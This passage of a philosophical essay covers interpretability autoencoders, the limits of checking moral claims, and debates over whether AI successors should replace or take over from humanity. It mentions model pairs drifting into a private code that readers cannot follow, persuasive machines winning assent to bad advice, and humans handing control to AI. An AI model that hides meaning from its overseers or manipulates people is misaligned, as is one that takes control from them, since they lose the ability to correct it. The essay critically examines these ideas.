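People can look inside a neural network, which gives them evidence that Juba and Sudan's Bob never has. A natural language autoencoder uses this access to turn a model's internal activity into text. One network writes the text, a second reconstructs the activity from the text alone, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original.

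Researchers using this method don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for, which partly answers the complaint that they find familiar concepts in networks because they search for them. But a description can produce an accurate reconstruction without being accurate in ordinary English. The network that writes the description and the one that rebuilds the state from it could drift into a private code, as the negotiation programs did, and use "left" to mean right without losing any reward. A stronger test would be to edit the description, rebuild the state from the edited version, put it back into the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes as an English reader would expect.

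Ted Chiang's story *The Evolution of Human Science* (2000) imagines a world where translation has fallen far behind discovery. Metahumans, people with greatly enhanced minds, share their research through a direct link between brains that ordinary humans can't use, and human journals receive only simplified accounts of it. Human scientists have mostly given up original research and instead interpret the metahumans' work by studying these accounts, taking apart metahuman devices and scanning metahuman laboratories from a distance. The narrator defends this work and reminds readers that humans no cleverer than themselves invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

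The cryptographers who studied Claude's lattice papers were also interpreting discoveries they hadn't made. But they were much better placed than Chiang's scholars, because they were reading human mathematics and could ask AI models for help. Whether this advantage lasts depends partly on how people organise the work. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI's part in mathematics, but warns that trying, as quickly as possible, to put the whole subject into a form computers can check could do lasting damage.

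### Why a moral claim has no such check

Ruth and Tarn could write their argument about the floodgate in Lean. Ruth might assume that killing an innocent person is always wrong, and prove that opening the gate is wrong. Tarn might assume that the right act is whichever leaves the fewest people dead, and prove that opening it is right. Lean would accept both proofs. If they combined their assumptions, Lean could confirm that the assumptions contradict each other, but it couldn't show which one to give up.

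Mathematicians also disagree about axioms, but they can usually live with the disagreement because results proved with an axiom and results proved without it can both stand. But Ruth and Tarn share a single gate, so only one of them can get their way.

Unlike minds also can't settle a disagreement about values by watching what happens. If an attack on a cipher works, the message becomes readable. But if Tarn opens the gate, the river will fall and the farmer will drown, whether or not opening it was right. Juba and Sudan's Bob can reject a bad interpretation because he can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. When Alice makes a claim about what he ought to value, he has to judge it by the values he already has, which are the ones she is asking him to change. A moral realist can accept this, since a claim can be true even if nobody can check it.

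A machine's good record in cryptography would not be evidence that its moral claims are right. To establish its record in ethics, people would need cases where they already knew the answer. Even if the machine agreed with them in all those cases, it might still be wrong in other cases where it disagreed with them.

People could see whether they came to endorse a machine's advice they had at first resisted. This would be some evidence that the advice was good, but a skilled persuader might win the same endorsement for bad advice. Hearing a second machine argue the opposite case could help people spot tricks and omissions, but it wouldn't give them a neutral way to choose between two honest arguments that started from different values.

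Parts of a moral argument can still be checked. Suppose the reservoir machine tells the councillors that low water will leave the fish dying slowly, and that fish react to injury much as dogs do. Biologists can test both claims. A councillor who already thinks it wrong to let a dog suffer would then have a reason to care about the fish, or would have to explain the difference. But if she has never cared about any animal, the machine could prove every claim it makes without giving her a reason to turn off the sprinkler. People would have the same difficulty persuading a descendant to spare them if it had never cared about anything like a human being.

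## Whether it matters if descendants stop sharing our values

Most people would be dismayed to learn that their descendants would not care about anyone like them. Robin Hanson, the economist who took up Moravec's phrase, thinks strangeness is a poor reason to oppose one's descendants. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argues against the idea of halting AI research until somebody can guarantee that AIs will keep human values, and he describes such a guarantee as total and eternal enslavement.

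### Hanson's case for favouring strange descendants

Hanson says evolution gave people a fear of powerful strangers who live alongside and compete with them. AI now sets off that fear, but he thinks it doesn't apply because future AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and holds that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Makers are giving AIs a tendency to value laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these values on. He also argues that natural selection favours instincts that make people favour their descendants, "even those who differ greatly from you".

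Selection is only a fact about which traits become common. It would favour a man who fathered 500 children through sperm banks, but few fathers of two think they have made a mistake. Hanson calls fighting one's descendants "a huge evolutionary mistake". Even if he is right, it may not be a mistake by the standards of the people who do it. To show that it is, he needs the premise that people should want what selection favours, and someone can reject that premise without getting any fact wrong.

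Selection doesn't favour kindness to descendants regardless of how strange they are, either. Under Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what the help costs the helper in offspring, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is roughly how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. For a child *r* is 1/2, so the help must bring more than twice what it costs. For a great-grandchild it must bring more than eight times as much. As *r* approaches zero, no realistic benefit is large enough. The rule applies only loosely to culture, but the same logic holds for Hanson's cultural genes. If a line of machines has lost nearly all of them, a maker who makes sacrifices for it is like a reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick. The chick grew up in her nest, but it carries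 none of her genes.

Hanson could answer that AIs do carry our traits, and he has a point about present models, which learned from human writing. But his argument weakens as later machines lose those traits. Selection and self-editing could remove laughter and liberty from a line of machines, even if each generation built the next. The last machine would still be our descendant, but humans would no longer have the reason Hanson gave for favouring it.

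He might do better to appeal to the bond between parent and child. Parents often go on loving a child who rejects everything they believe in, which is a good reason to expect, and even want, some affection for the first mind children. But that bond hardly extends to descendants thirty generations away, for whom few people feel anything, and it doesn't require parents to stand aside if one child threatens the others.

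Hanson also compares opponents of AI to someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth, in case the settlers' descendants overwhelm those who stayed. He says there is no rival group to oppose before there are any settlers. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. With AI, that exception could cover almost everyone who has or wants biological children. Parents can object to a plan that endangers their children without being prejudiced against the beings it would create.

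The charge of enslavement is also too broad. A slave already has wishes for an owner to override, but a machine has none until its makers train it, so they can't let it choose its first values. Hanson's laughter and liberty are also values that people instil. His complaint is stronger against makers who would forbid a mature mind from ever changing, because by then it might have wishes of its own.

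### Dietrich's better successors

In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that people have a duty to build machines morally superior to themselves and then to bring about human extinction.

In Dietrich's account, moral growth depends on a "Copernican turn". A child who enjoys pulling the wings off flies learns that other beings have fears and hopes too. Since the child matters, and the others are like the child, they matter as well. Making this turn takes sympathy as well as reasoning. Dietrich thinks morality requires people to keep improving in this way, because otherwise they will go on doing horrible things to each other and to animals. But he doubts they can improve much further. Evolution left humans with strong preferences for their kin, their group and mating, and he traces child abuse and racism to these preferences. A machine with human intelligence and sympathy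 but no such past could be better than us, and he writes that our continued existence beside it would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental".

Dietrich's evidence for the limit is weak. He reports that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and explains this by comparison with male langurs, which kill the infants of their predecessors. But the best predictor of a rare event can still be a poor guide to individuals. If having a stepfather raised the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would be a strong predictor, yet 999 in 1,000 stepfathers would be harmless. Dietrich himself notes that whole nations came to see slavery as wrong, though the practice continues illegally. A machine can also pick up group bias without having ape ancestors. GPT-4o, whose choices put different values on American and Japanese lives, presumably got this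 bias from text.

Dietrich uses a human standard to argue that the machines would be better than humans, which is reasonable, since people can recognise someone kinder than themselves. If the machines were better only by a standard of their own, like Tarn's "ought*", people would have no evident reason to give way. But the human standard is a problem for Dietrich's conclusion, because by that standard other beings' hopes and fears matter. A machine that had completed the Copernican turn would count the hopes of the humans who wanted to go on living and having children, so it ought to be among the first to object to their extinction.

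Dietrich could say that human extinction might be painless and would spare other animals much suffering. But machines wise enough to replace people might also be able to help them behave better. And a duty to improve is different from a duty to supply a replacement. A man with a violent temper ought to control it, and perhaps ought to move out if he can't, but nobody thinks he has a duty to die after finding his family a calmer father.

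Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* makes an objection that relies more on partiality towards our own kind. She contrasts our evolution from apes with a world in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She would prefer a future that belongs to humanity's actual descendants, even if it contained less total good. Dietrich might call this the group preference he wants to leave behind. But even without that preference, the llamas' conduct is hard to defend, since they took away the chimps' future without asking. Panickssery does think a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

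### How much disappears with one value

Hanson and Dietrich both assume that the future could be very good without people in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of halting AI research, argued in a 2009 essay that such a future would be good only if a great deal of human value survived in detail. For example, minds with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Moravec's uploaded person, who kept reducing their boredom to think for longer, would be moving in that direction.

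Suppose the worth of a future depends on ten things, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth has 90% of the maximum worth if we add the scores, but none if we multiply them. Yudkowsky thinks value is often closer to the second case.

It probably has some of each. A world without music would be poorer but hardly worthless. A world in which nobody felt anything seems different, as in a story from Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?*, where a machine that wants only paperclips kills everyone and converts the galaxy. The machine isn't conscious. It makes no art, does no science beyond what paperclips require, and erases human history because the records contain usable atoms. A better formula might be

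worth = consciousness × (music + friendship + knowledge + …)

On this formula, a descendant could lose several of the things in brackets and still have a life worth living, but without consciousness none of those things would count. Philosophers disagree about what belongs outside the brackets. Variety among descendants also offers some protection. If one machine controls everything and doesn't care about friendship, it has no reason to devote resources to it. Among a million independent minds with different gaps in their values, some would probably still have friends.

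One objection is that we shouldn't ask more of machines than of our grandchildren, since human generations have always diverged from their ancestors. Many Europeans in 1500 thought the authorities should punish heresy, and they would have found a tolerant country shocking. Hardly anyone now wishes those Europeans had been able to fix their descendants' values.

We judge the outcome by the values that won, so our approval is weak evidence that the change was good. If religious persecution had won, its heirs would presumably approve too. A descendant that replayed one experience forever would presumably also approve of what it had become. The objection does show that the makers' disapproval isn't enough to condemn a change, since the people of 1500 would have disapproved of religious freedom.

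Past changes in values were also much smaller than the one Yudkowsky fears. People in 1500 and people now get bored, grieve for their dead and fuss over babies, partly because they have nearly the same genes. Nothing comparable keeps a machine's values from changing once it can rewrite them. Past experience therefore gives people a reason to tolerate descendants who have a different religion or no marriages at all, but it offers little guidance about descendants who have stopped feeling anything.

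### Roden's impasse

Alexander can stipulate that his paperclip machine has no experiences, but people might have no way of knowing whether a real descendant has any. Roden thinks this creates a dilemma. People could account for posthumans, which means judging in advance whether it would be good to create them, or they could discount them and consider only what a technology will do for humans and modestly enhanced humans.

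Discounting looks irresponsible, since human actions would bring posthumans about and the stakes could be enormous. But accounting may be impossible if posthumans have thoughts or experiences that we can't imagine. Roden's example is Economics 2.0, a system in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* that trades too fast for anyone with a personal stream of consciousness to keep up, and pulverises inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. Stross, as the author, can make this dreadful, but Roden says that people faced with real posthumans couldn't assume that a world with only posthumans was worse than one with only humans.

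Calling the descendants "enhanced" wouldn't settle whether the change matters, because they might gain abilities we have no concepts for while losing others we prize. The Borg of *Star Trek*, for example, have great collective powers because they suppress their members' individual minds.

Roden responds by denying that the ignorance is permanent. Posthumans would be particular beings with a particular history, so people could learn what they were like once some existed. Our own technology might produce them, so we have an interest in understanding them. He concludes that this gives us an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman.

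The last step is doubtful. People have an interest in knowing how a new virus would spread, but that doesn't justify releasing it. What they learn is also useful only if they can still act on it. Suppose the successors are equally likely to make the future better by 10 points or worse by 100. If people could undo a bad result without any loss, trying would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average. If they couldn't, it would be worth 5 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Posthumans in Roden's sense are especially poor candidates for a trial. They count as posthuman only once they can function and reproduce outside the human system, so by the time anyone could observe them, it might be too late to stop the experiment.

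A precautionary reply is to create no posthumans until somebody can judge them. But if people could judge posthumans only once some existed, the wait would never end. Waiting might also mean missing something of great value, since Roden allows that some posthuman futures could be transcendently good. If the 10 points are changed to 200, the irreversible gamble is worth 50 on average, and the impasse is that nobody knows which number to use. Whichever number is right, waiting has the advantage that people can still go ahead later, while a decision to go ahead may be impossible to reverse.

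Roden also makes the choice starker than it is. People whose planet Economics 2.0 is about to pulverise can object without evaluating anyone's inner life. If human volunteers were altered gradually, each could report what had changed, at least at first. Those reports would be somewhat suspect, because an altered mind tends to approve of its own alterations, but friends and relatives could compare the volunteer with the person they had known.

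### The dispute over AI successionism

In 2025 and 2026 a version of this argument moved from philosophy into journalism. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), by Laura Spinney, begins at a Silicon Valley dinner party where everyone worked in AI. According to one guest's paraphrase, the host said they were the last generation that would need to think about "procreating biologically", because they could upload their consciousnesses instead. A single secondhand remark is weak evidence of what the industry believes. The remark also confuses having children with living on oneself. A child is a new person, while an upload is supposed to be the same person, so the host was describing a way to avoid needing heirs.

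Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Samuel defines AI successionists as those who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if people went extinct. Dan Faggella, the organiser, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further.

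In Faggella's image, consciousness is what matters, so his case depends on the successors being conscious. A company researcher at the same event relied on inheritance, as Hanson does. The researcher was content for humans to disappear because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a library preserves human text too, and nobody would say humanity had survived if only its libraries remained.

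In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks what "us" means in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why the word couldn't include AI systems as well. Perhaps it could. "We survived" might then be true even after every human had died, but the broader definition wouldn't have saved any of them.

Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who claims to speak for the cosmos, but it doesn't settle how people should treat a conscious machine, whose life would be valuable to the machine itself. Samuel also doesn't want to keep humanity as it is. She argues that people have always changed themselves, and that humanism needs an account of which changes to welcome.

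In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes two ways digital beings might take over. People could upload their own minds, or they could build independent AIs that replace them. Torres doubts that an upload would be the same person, since two copies could run at once, one in France and one in China, and nobody can be in both places. The investor Peter Thiel favors neither route. When an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, he hesitated, then said yes, and explained that he wanted a radically transformed body, not a program that simulated him.

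In October 2026, Torres (2026) objected to the word "successionism", which Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström had both written about. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres argued that the word draws attention to people who want AI to displace humanity, and away from those who want transformed humans to replace the biological species. Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionist, but not people who hope that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds that hope implausible because the humans would be useless and would use up resources.

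The distinction helps identify who is proposing what, but not how much human value would survive. An upload that had edited itself for a thousand years could be stranger than a model trained on human letters and novels. The prediction that ordinary humans would die out depends on what posthumans care about. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that collected the rest could easily leave Earth its share if it cared about people even slightly, but might take that too if it didn't care at all. Torres also lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the pro-extinctionists, while granting that he would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. The case against Amodei rests largely on where a posthuman future would probably lead, and someone can misjudge where a plan leads without wanting the result.

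The same month, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the operating system. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, notes the irony, since Musk had ended a friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page over Page's enthusiasm for digital successors. Musk had also fired an xAI employee, Michael Druggan, who said that people should accept their fate if a worthy successor used their atoms to build data centres. The AI critic Gary Marcus commented that "bootloaders exist to be replaced", though a bootloader usually stays on the machine and runs again at the next start. Musk here judges humanity's success by the superintelligence it launches, but doesn't say what should happen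 to people afterwards.

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the writer David A. Price calls people untroubled by replacement "cheerful apocalyptics", and names the AI researcher Richard Sutton as their distinguished advocate. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view might appeal to people who build AI because they may want to think well of work they also believe could end humanity, and believing that the replacement will be an improvement comforts them. This may explain why the view has spread, but Faggella's argument about consciousness could still be sound.

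Many more people in the field seem to favour a milder outcome. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", in which humans survive but entrust their future to a benevolent AI. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo estimated that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei had rejected the idea the week before, but Williams thinks Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, complains that advocates have barely considered how such a transition could happen when the vast majority of people don't want it.

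Shared values matter more in a handover than in a succession, even though a handover sounds safer. While people keep some control, they can correct a machine whose values are slightly wrong. Once they give up that control, they depend on the machine having understood what they meant by "benevolent" and on its values staying good through every later change.
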